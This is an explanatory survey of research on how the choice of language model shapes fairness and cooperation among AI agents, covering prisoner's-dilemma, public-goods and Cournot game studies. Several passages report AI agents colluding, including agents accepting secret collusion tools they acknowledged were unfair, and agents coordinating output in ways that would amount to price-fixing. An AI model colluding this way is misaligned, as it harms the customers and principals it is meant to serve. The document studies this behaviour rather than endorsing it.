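# How the Choice of Language Model Affects Fairness and Cooperation Among AI Agents

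## What fairness, cooperation and capability mean for groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, chooses each action in a series of steps, for example which message to send, what price to offer or how to vote. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes any autonomous system able to perceive its surroundings and act towards a goal. Several agents form a multi-agent system when their actions affect one another's results. Examples include two shopping assistants haggling over a used bicycle, a team of ten software agents that pass each other data, and a panel of agents that ranks job applicants.

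Whoever chooses the language model for each agent may consider only price or speed. Yet when Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play the same games, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. How much such a gap matters for negotiations, shared budgets or decisions about people depends on what one means by "fair", "cooperative" and "capable", and researchers use each of these words in several senses.

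### The model and everything around it

The underlying model, the large language model that produces an agent's decisions, is one of many design choices. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt a laboratory experiment on justice with agents in place of students, sorts these choices into four layers. The bottom layer is the model, including whatever it learned from its training data. The second is the agent itself, which consists of the prompt (its written instructions), the persona (a character such as "university student") and the memory that carries earlier events forward. The third is the rules of interaction, which determine who speaks when, who sees which messages and what counts as agreement. The top layer is the workflow, which covers the task, its incentives and the order of its steps.

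Zhang and colleagues compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible without determining it. The comparison is loose, but an agent's behavior does also depend on its prompt. If one team runs on GPT with a terse prompt and another on Claude with a long one, a difference in their results could come from the model, the prompt or both. Deck and colleagues found that just writing the personas in Spanish instead of English left more groups without an agreement. They also warn against "translation hacking", where a researcher adjusts such details until the desired result appears. A clean comparison changes only the model. It is better still to repeat the comparison under several prompts, because wording that works well for one model may work badly for another.

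Temperature and reasoning effort can be counted as part of the model or as part of its surroundings. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and reasoning effort controls how much working the model produces before it answers. The person who deploys the model sets both, so "the same model" may differ somewhat between two studies.

### Fair to whom

In some studies, fairness means only that the agents end up with similar results. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), for instance, measure how evenly ten agents share the completed tasks in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. This is easy to compute but rather hard to interpret, because agents have no living expenses. If one company owns all ten, an uneven spread harms nobody directly, though Yadav and colleagues treat it as a possible sign of poor coordination.

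The stakes change when agents act for different people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the term "principal" for the person or organisation an agent acts for. Equal treatment of principals means, for example, that a buyer does not pay more because the buyer's agent runs on a weaker or more yielding model. Treating agents equally does not guarantee that their principals are treated equally, since two agents may split 100 dollars evenly while one serves a single client and the other a club of fifty.

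Fairness also concerns people whom no agent represents. For example, a group of agents that screens loan applications may treat equally good applicants differently by sex, race or religion. Measures of this kind of fairness compare groups of people, for example through the gap between men's and women's approval rates. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (2026), a rapid review of the literature, separates them from measures of how agents behave towards each other. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) compares bias scores for single models with scores for teams that combine them. This comparison is useful because a team's bias may differ from that of its members.

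Fairness can also depend on how agents reach a decision and how they talk to each other. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) takes three terms from organisational psychology. Distributional fairness concerns outcomes, procedural fairness concerns whether the process is consistent and neutral, and interactional fairness concerns respect in tone and the quality of explanations. In Binkyte's disaster-relief example, one agent demands 70 per cent of the supplies for its zone without giving a reason, and the agent for the neighbouring zone refuses. The same request succeeds when the first agent cites an overnight rise in critical cases and offers to discuss the balance.

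In Binkyte's small trial with GPT-4, an agent rejected an equal split because the proposal was rude. However, its instructions had told it to assess tone and justification, so the refusal is weak evidence of what a model would do without such instructions. Binkyte treats fairness only as observable behaviour and does not assume that the agents feel slighted.

A group of agents can fail at fairness, cooperation or capability even when each member looks fine alone. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, writes in *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Similarly, *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) treats fairness as a property of the negotiation rather than of any one negotiator. In its experiments, an agent instructed to follow one theory of justice did not reliably score best on that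 theory's measure.

### Cooperation without fairness, and the reverse

An agent cooperates when it takes the action that benefits the group, and its cooperation rate is the share of its decisions in which it cooperates. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's version, two players who both cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who both defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does, but two defectors earn a total of 2 points, compared with 6 for two cooperators.

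Judging the same outcomes by equality changes their ranking. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both perfectly equal, while the most unequal result, 5 against 0, occurs when one player cooperates and the other defects. An agent can therefore have a cooperation rate of 100 per cent and still leave its principal with nothing. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates cooperativeness from pure altruism. The foundation wants agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present.

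Cooperation between agents is sometimes harmful, as when two sellers' agents work together to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, where agents cooperate although they ought to compete. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding and found that agents could acknowledge that the tools were unfair and still accept them.

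Even without collusion, a cooperative model is not necessarily generous. In Affonso's games, the models that cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less than the others when bargaining.

### Working out a Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is a common measure of inequality. It runs from 0, when all agents earn the same, to nearly 1, when one agent earns everything. It is the sum of the differences in earnings between each pair of agents, divided by the product of the average earnings and the square of the number of agents.

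Suppose four agents earn 1, 2, 3 and 6, an average of 3. The gaps between the six pairs are 1, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, which add up to 16. Dividing this by the average times the square of the number of agents (3 × 4 × 4 = 48) gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.33.

| Earnings of the four agents | Total | Lowest | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 12 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 0 | 0.33 |
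| 0, 0, 0, 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The highest possible inequality score for a group of n agents is (n − 1)/n, reached when one agent takes everything. This limit is 0.75 for four agents and 0.99 for a hundred, so it is risky to compare scores between groups of those sizes.

Groups of agents earning 1, 2, 3, 6 and 0, 3, 4, 5 have the same total, Gini coefficient and gap between top and bottom, but one agent in the second group gets nothing. A group in which everyone earns 1 has a Gini coefficient of 0, the most equal score possible, although it is worse off than a group in which everyone earns 3. The coefficient also doesn't account for how much work each agent did. If the agent with 6 points contributed half of the group's effort, someone who believes in reward by contribution would see nothing wrong with 1, 2, 3, 6.

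### Normative performance

Normative performance is how well an agent's or a group's conduct meets a stated norm, such as equal division, reciprocity or a guaranteed minimum. There is no standard score for it. Yadav and colleagues count how often an agent truthfully answers requests for information. Affonso measures the share of a sum that a model offers the other player. In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) have a model write a text for one side of a local dispute, then rate on a five-point scale how well the text preserves the other side's objections. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so saying that one model behaves better than another means little without naming the norm and the measure.

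An agent can also understand a norm without following it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* uses the term normative competence for the capacity to perceive and reason about social norms, and normative compliance for the tendency to follow them. A model may explain why an equal split is fair and then claim the larger share. The essay also distinguishes agents that comply only to escape the consequences of a breach from agents that would comply anyway, though the two can look identical in a short experiment.

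### Stand-ins for capability

Capability means general problem-solving ability. Nobody can measure that directly, so studies fall back on stand-ins.

One measure of capability is Chatbot Arena Elo, which Yadav and colleagues use. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A formula from chess turns the votes into ratings. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and on the usual chess scale a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. The votes reflect which replies people like to the questions they happen to ask, which is quite different from how well a model carries a plan through twenty rounds of bargaining. The ratings also depend on the mix of questions. Palazzolo's *A New (and Better) Approach to Measuring LLMs' Intelligence Has Arrived* reported findings from LMSYS,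 the organisation behind the ratings, on how models' performance changed between ordinary questions and harder ones.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores models using tests rather than votes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 averages nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. The tests are mainly text-based and in English, and none of them involves agents bargaining with one another or dividing a resource.

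The tests in the index also keep changing, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0 had already moved away from saturated knowledge tests. Artificial Analysis used nine tests for version 4.1.1, but by version 5.0.1 it had dropped five of them and kept the other four only in newer or narrower forms.

A less obvious mismatch arises when scores come from different model settings. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) presents teamwork scores from the models' default setting alongside index scores from their highest reasoning setting. The best models also often have similar scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported gaps as small as 3 percentage points across the top 15 models on benchmarks in fields such as tax and corporate finance. When gaps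 are that small, a study of only the leading models includes little variation in capability.

Parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, has become a poor guide to capability, although it looks more objective. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored within one point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion, more than sixty times as many, on the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose parameter count, like that of many commercial models, is not public.

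The remaining measure of capability is the developer's own tiers. Anthropic sells Haiku models below its Sonnet and Opus models, and OpenAI has sold Nano and Mini versions below its full-size ones. Affonso uses tiers to compare models from a single developer, where they are most informative. No common scale exists for comparing one company's middle tier with another's, and a new small model can outperform an old large one. Models in different tiers may also differ in more than capability. Shah and colleagues saw a Haiku model refuse manipulative requests that a Sonnet model often answered, and could not rule out that a change in safety policy caused the difference.

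### Three routes from the model to the outcome

A group of agents might share its earnings evenly when it runs on one model and unevenly when it runs on another. The difference could be due to disposition, competence or match.

A model's disposition, which many researchers call its "propensity", is what it tends to choose when it is capable of each option. For example, an agent that withholds information it could share at no cost shows a disposition. Shah and colleagues define capability as what a model can do when asked directly under benign conditions, and propensity as what it tends to do once the user applies pressure. Small tendencies can add up to group habits. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) warns that the choice of model can by itself bias the norms that emerge in a society of agents.

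In present models, a measured disposition is not a fixed trait, because it depends on the prompt and test setting as well as the model. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) predicts that future models will have more persistent dispositions, on the grounds that highly malleable ones are poorly suited to autonomous work.

Competence is a model's ability to carry out its choices. In the environment that Yadav and colleagues built, each agent must ask the right others for missing information and submit each task once it has all the information. An agent that intends to help may still ask too few others or forget to submit, which lowers the group's earnings just as refusing would. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation essay, cautions that agents may also look cooperative only because they are too weak at strategy to pursue their own goals,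 which could give false reassurance.

Match is how well an agent's model fits the models the other agents run on. Hammond and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5 extra training in driving rules. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so the failures came from the mismatch, not from either model's disposition or competence.

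Signs of similarity can also change what agents choose. In the prisoner's dilemma games in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), pairs of agents typically defect, but they begin to cooperate as a signal indicates that they are more alike.

Match is the reason to describe a group by the models its agents run on. In a same-model population, all agents run on the same model, while a mixed-model population uses more than one. Models from one developer that share a training lineage form a model family, so a mixed population drawn from one family may be less varied than it looks. Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or closely related ones. It may prevent clashes like the one between the two drivers, but it also means that any flaw in the model affects everyone who uses it.

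Researchers need different experiments to tell the three routes apart. An easy task removes most of the competence problem. Software that automatically answers every request for help removes an agent's choice to withhold it. To see the effect of match, a researcher keeps one agent's model fixed and changes the models of its counterparts. When ten copies of one model play only each other, as in the basic version of Yadav and colleagues' experiment, all three routes affect a single score.

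## Strategic games played by many different models

Affonso's April 2026 study had 25 models from seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba) play 38 standard games from experimental economics. Many of the models played one another as well as copies of themselves. The study ran 51,906 trials, each a complete game, usually of ten rounds.

Ten of the games test cooperation. They include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players pay into a pot that is multiplied and split equally among them. The other games cover coordination, trust, fairness, bargaining, auctions, risk and reasoning about what other players will do.

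Before each choice, the model received a prompt with the rules, the results so far and the total number of rounds. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F and shuffled their order, so that a model could not cooperate merely because it was biased towards the word "cooperate".

Sixteen of the models, most of them small and cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs that follow a fixed rule. The plan was five trials for each pairing in each game. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the fixed-rule programs, with one trial for each. These nine account for fewer than 4,000 of the 51,906 trials.

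Some of the programs always cooperate or always defect, and others respond to the other player. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In each round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Total scores over ten rounds vary widely depending on which models are paired.

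| Player A | Player B | A earns | B earns | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 9 | 14 | 23 | 0.11 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Always cooperates | Defects only in round 10 | 27 | 32 | 59 | 0.04 |

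A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector loses the first round 0 to 5. Both then defect for nine rounds at 1 point each, so the tit-for-tat player finishes with 9 points to the defector's 14. The same player scores 30 against a copy of itself, so the inequality comes from the pairing.

Two players who always defect earn equal scores, as do two who always cooperate, and pairs of language models show the same pattern. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 12,000 ten-round games between copies of the same model. The two copies finished with exactly equal scores in about 32 per cent of the games. Equality was higher when both copies mostly defected or both mostly cooperated than at intermediate levels of cooperation.

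The table also gives a rough idea of how changing models could affect scores. If a company's purchasing agent and a supplier's agent both play tit-for-tat, each scores 30 points. If the company then switches to a model that always defects, its agent scores more than the supplier's, but both do much worse than before, with 14 points for the company's agent and 9 for the supplier's.

### Similar skill, different willingness

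The 25 models were about equally good at coordination games, where players gain by settling on compatible choices. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 0.06, compared with 0.11 for strategic depth, a score for how well a model reasons about other players' reasoning.

Cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Their coefficient of variation, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.5, roughly eight times the figure for coordination. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. This puts them near the middle of the models, but the comparison is loose because the models' rates pool ten games, most of them repeated.

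The models' similar coordination scores suggest that most of the gap in cooperation comes from disposition rather than competence. Someone who chose a model by testing its strategic skill would miss the gap. A trial with the small Mistral or Alibaba model cost about half a cent, compared with 15 cents for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found no detectable difference between these small models and Opus in coordination, competition or strategic depth, but the small models' cooperation rates were 22 to 34 points lower.

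The models also differed in generosity. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 tokens, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, close to the human average of 40, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the trust game, an investor sends tokens to a second player, who receives triple the amount and decides how many to return. The trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The more trusting models were not always more cooperative. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59 on trust, slightly above Anthropic's average, but cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time.

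### How much the developer explains

Affonso calls the developer the strongest predictor of cooperation and trust, ahead of a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. The supporting table gives averages and ranges for each developer but does not show how much of the variation each factor explains. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the developer accounts for a little over a third of the variation in cooperation among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That is a large share for one factor, but most of the variation is between models from the same company. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent among OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's.

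Anthropic's models are the most alike, both in their choices and in how they explain them. Affonso compared the wording models used to explain their moves. Anthropic's models used similar wording and often referred to fairness and mutual benefit. OpenAI's models tended to give explanations that resembled those of other companies' models more than one another's. When Anthropic's models were excluded, explanations from the same developer's models were no more alike than explanations from different developers' models.

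Cooperation rates differed even among Anthropic's models. The four Opus and Sonnet models cooperated 69.0 to 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the cheaper Haiku 4.5. Affonso suggests that more capable models may cooperate more, but this needs evidence from other studies too. Part of the gap may also come from the opponents, because Haiku played many uncooperative language models, while Opus and Sonnet played only the fixed programs. Haiku's opponents had cooperated in the previous round about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for Opus 4.6's opponents.

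If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each kind of move as it did before, its cooperation rate after the first round would have risen from about 37 to 51 per cent, closing nearly half of the gap. This estimate probably overstates the role of the opponents, since programs like tit-for-tat cooperate more with a model that cooperates.

Affonso attributes the differences between companies to training. Anthropic uses constitutional AI, in which a model learns from judgements based on written principles, while other developers rely more on ratings from people. The study did not vary how models were trained, so this explanation remains a guess. Models from the same company can also differ widely, so neither method explains much by itself.

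### What a new version can change

Affonso emphasises a fall from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent at OpenAI and a rise from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent at Google. The OpenAI comparison starts with a Mini model and ends with a Nano, which is a smaller type. The table below arranges the same data so that each row follows one type of model.

| Type of model | Cooperation rate (%) | Next version | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|
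| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3 | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5 | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3 |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1 | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7 | GPT-5.3: 23.0 | GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5 | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8 |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7 | |
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0 | Sonnet 4.6: 70.9 | |
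| Claude Opus | Opus 4.5: 70.4 | Opus 4.6: 71.5 | |

Cooperation still falls sharply among OpenAI's Mini models, with the defection rate rising from 49.7 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 93.7 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso warns that a company moving from the first model to the second would find that its agent "defects 33 times more frequently", but this is a mistake, since the defection rate less than doubles. The figure of 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

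The study measured the small models best, with several hundred cooperation trials each, but their results do not represent a whole generation well. OpenAI's full-size models became less cooperative and then recovered, and Google's Pro model became less cooperative, whereas the Flash models had been becoming more so. The full-size and Pro rates come from only 56 to 90 trials each, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 do not overlap, nor do those for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. An update that looks minor from its version number can apparently change cooperation by 20 points or more. Claude's rates barely changed, though the study covers only one update each for Sonnet and Opus.

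Cooperation may have recovered in OpenAI's newer small models too. In data that Han and colleagues assembled in August and September 2026, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 60.6 per cent of the time. They used a different prompt and had the model play only itself, which could explain part of the rise from GPT-5 Nano's 1.5 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both studies, had similar rates in each (39.8 and 41.5 per cent), which gives mild support for comparing them. But its rate in the newer study ranged from 17 to 69 per cent depending on the language and the stakes, so the close match may be a coincidence.

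### The last round

The models knew that most games would last ten rounds. In round ten, neither player can punish a defection later, so a player who cares only about points should defect. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People do not follow it fully, and typically 10 to 20 per cent still cooperate in the final round.

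Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round and in 56.9 per cent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in round one and 54.1 per cent in round nine, but never in round ten. GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop at the end, from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

A model's overall cooperation rate can obscure how it behaves at the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Mini have fairly similar overall rates, but Affonso describes GPT-4o Mini's cooperation as declining steadily over the game rather than collapsing in the last round. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet's overall rate rose by only 2 points, while its last-round cooperation rose from 32.2 to 58.9 per cent.

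Affonso suggests that the newest Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, because their explanations still mention fairness in round ten. Affonso also acknowledges that the models may just not apply backward induction to this kind of choice. A model that values cooperation might keep cooperating in unfamiliar situations, while one that missed an opportunity to defect might take it once a prompt points it out.

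An agent that cooperates to the end finishes with 27 points, against 32 for a partner that defects only in round ten. This loss is small in a game where every round counts equally, but it could be much larger in a real deal where the final step is the payment. The larger models never played each other, so it is unclear whether Claude would keep cooperating with a partner like Gemini.

### How models respond to a partner's last move

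Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. For Claude Opus 4.6, these rates were 92.8 and 4.5 per cent, which is close to tit-for-tat. Affonso calls such models "strict reciprocators". GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1 and 1.0 per cent, so its partner's cooperation made almost no difference. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), so a partner could do slightly better by defecting.

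Google's Gemini 3 models are labelled "grudge-holders" because they cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time after a defection. The evidence for a grudge is weak, since Gemini 3 Pro cooperated only slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.6 (after about 5 of 181 defections, compared with about 8 of 179). GPT-4.1 cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time, which meets the stated definition of a grudge-holder, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

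The definition is also flawed, because a perfect tit-for-tat player would score zero without holding a grudge, since it never cooperates right after its partner defects. A player holds a grudge if it keeps defecting after its partner starts cooperating again.

This distinction would matter in practice because agents make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players cooperate for two rounds and one then defects by accident, they take turns defecting for the rest of the game and finish with 26 points each. Two grim trigger players who have the same accident finish with 17 each, because both soon defect permanently.

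A model's apparent response to its partner may also be partly habit. Han and colleagues separated the influence of a model's own previous move from the influence of its partner's. The model's own move had the stronger influence in all five models they analysed in detail, although the difference was modest for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen was even slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. Affonso's rates do not separate the two influences, so a model that began by cooperating with tit-for-tat and simply kept doing so would look like a reciprocator. But habit cannot explain everything, because the cooperative Claude models changed their behaviour sharply when they faced a program that always defects.

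### Stakes, language and persona

Affonso planned to repeat the games with other cover stories, goals and personalities but did not do so at scale. Han and colleagues did part of this test with FAIRGAME, a software framework that runs language models through repeated games. Each of five models played 2,000 games against copies of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which each player wants the smallest penalty. In the basic version, players each get a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets 10.

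The researchers then multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Defecting still gives the smaller penalty whatever the partner does, and two cooperators still do better than two defectors, so game theory predicts no change in behaviour. However, all five models behaved differently when the penalties were scaled.

| Model | Penalties × 0.01 | Basic penalties | Penalties × 1,000 |
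|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models when the penalties for mutual cooperation and mutual defection were 0.02 and 0.06, and the most cooperative when they were 2,000 and 6,000. Its cooperation rate did not increase steadily with the penalties, falling from 87.7 per cent at ten times the basic penalties to 65.4 per cent at a hundred times, then rising to 86.5 per cent at a thousand times.

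Han and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for this but could not distinguish between them. For example, small fractions may be rare in training data, or models may weigh the penalties against parts of the story that stay the same when the penalties change.

The choice of model still mattered more than any other single factor, explaining 45 per cent of the variation in average cooperation across combinations of model, language and stakes. The stakes alone explained 6 per cent and the language alone less than 2 per cent. But another 18 per cent came from models reacting differently to the stakes, and 17 per cent from models reacting differently to the language. No single correction for playing in French, for example, would therefore suit every model. Averages across models are also misleading here, because opposite reactions cancel out.

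At the basic stakes, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 44 per cent of the time in English, 26 per cent in Vietnamese and 69 per cent in Chinese. The Chinese figure needs some caution because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the numbers as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward, an error that Han and colleagues kept from the original FAIRGAME files. The English and Vietnamese prompts did not have this error.

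These percentages average the results of prompts that told the model it was cooperative and prompts that told it that it was selfish. Qwen cooperated 7 per cent of the time when told it was cooperative and 80 per cent when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the crime story. A "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police, which in this game means betraying the partner. Affonso's neutral letters avoid this confusion, but an agent working in a company will encounter many ambiguous words.

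A new version of a model can also respond differently to being told that it is cooperative. When no penalty was larger than 1, telling Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that it was cooperative rather than selfish raised its cooperation by 58 points. The same change lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation by 46 points. A prompt that increased cooperation in the old model could therefore reduce it after an upgrade.

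*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier FAIRGAME study with older models, supports the same conclusion. Groups of three agents played a public goods game in which each agent could keep 10 points or put them into a pot, which the game multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided equally. With a multiplier of 2, an agent that contributes alone gets back 6.67 points, but if all three contribute, each gets back 20. Cooperation generally rose with the multiplier.

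When the prompt called the agents selfish, cooperation fell to between 0 and 2 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, so the models barely differed. When the prompt called the agents cooperative, the differences between models and between languages reappeared. GPT-4o cooperated far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved about the same in both. The largest gap between the languages was 29 points.

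Huynh and colleagues averaged only 6 to 10 runs per condition in this game. They also contradict themselves about which languages encourage defection in their prisoner's dilemma data, naming Arabic in one place and English in another. Their results are better evidence that language affects how agents play than that any particular language makes them selfish.

Experiments can also vary whether the partner stays the same. People in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when partners were shuffled. This makes sense, as it is harder to reward or punish someone you may not meet again. The models mostly did not react this way. Gemma's rate fell by just 5 points, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, so an agent like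 it could be a good long-term partner but easy for strangers to exploit.

Comparing models across studies also requires caution. Qwen had a perfect record in this experiment, but different Qwen models cooperated 49.4 per cent (Affonso) and 43.5 per cent (Han and colleagues) of the time in the other two.

Developers can also change an agent without changing the game or the model. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest in which entrants wrote only the code around the model, such as code for memory and calculations, and could not choose the model.

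### Fairness reasoning about bids and quantities

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used two games in which agents can cooperate by degrees. This makes it easier to see how a model moves from selfish play to cooperation than when it can only choose between two letters. They give figures only for Google's Gemini Pro but write that other models behave similarly.

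In the resource game, two agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share in proportion to it. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, selfish play leads both to bid 0.5. Each gets half of the resource, worth 1, for a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half, but their profits rise to 0.9 each.

Agents told to think only about the current round settled on the selfish bids. Agents given another prompt learned to bid low together, but that prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and told them to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. The result therefore tests whether Gemini can follow a cooperative strategy, not whether it would choose one on its own.

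The other game is a Cournot game, a standard model of competition in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers everyone's profit per unit. In one run with two agents, each agent's profit was its own quantity multiplied by 15 minus the total quantity. If each agent pursues only its own profit, both choose 5 and earn 25 each. They earn the most together if both choose 3.75, which gives each about 28.1. Both agents started at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75.

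Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a formula. For two agents, it is

V = own profit + θ × (other's profit) − (γ/2) × (difference between their actions)²

An agent with θ = 0 ignores the other's profit, and one with θ = 1 values the other's profit as much as its own. The higher γ is, the more strongly an agent is drawn to do the same as the other. If γ is zero, the choice that maximises V satisfies θ = (15 − 2 × own quantity − other's quantity) / other's quantity. This gives θ = (15 − 8 − 5) / 5 = 0.4 for the first agent when it cut its quantity to 4 against the other's 5, and θ = 1 when both had reached 3.75.

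The formula summarises the agents' choices well, but one quantity per round cannot determine two unknown weights, so the value of 0.4 depends on assuming that γ was zero. Yao and colleagues also rely on the agents' written reasoning, which mentions matching the opponent's move and equalising profits, but that reasoning may not reflect what caused the agents' choices.

Cooperation again broke down in the last round, when the agent went back to its most profitable selfish choice. This result comes from a quite different game but fits Affonso's finding that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round ten. If the agents represented rival producers, the earlier cooperation would amount to collusion.

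The agents were also fair only when they valued the good similarly. If one valued it slightly more, they still acted alike, even though the other could have earned more by playing selfishly, but if the difference was large, both switched abruptly to selfish play. Agents that represent real buyers and sellers would often face such differences, because the people or firms they act for rarely have the same needs or budgets.

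## Groups of agents deliberating on principles of justice

Some researchers have asked groups of agents what a fair society would look like and had them talk until they agreed. An agent's moves in a prisoner's dilemma show how it treats one partner, but not its view on this broader question. The best-known version of the group task began as an experiment with students.

### Choosing a principle behind a veil of ignorance

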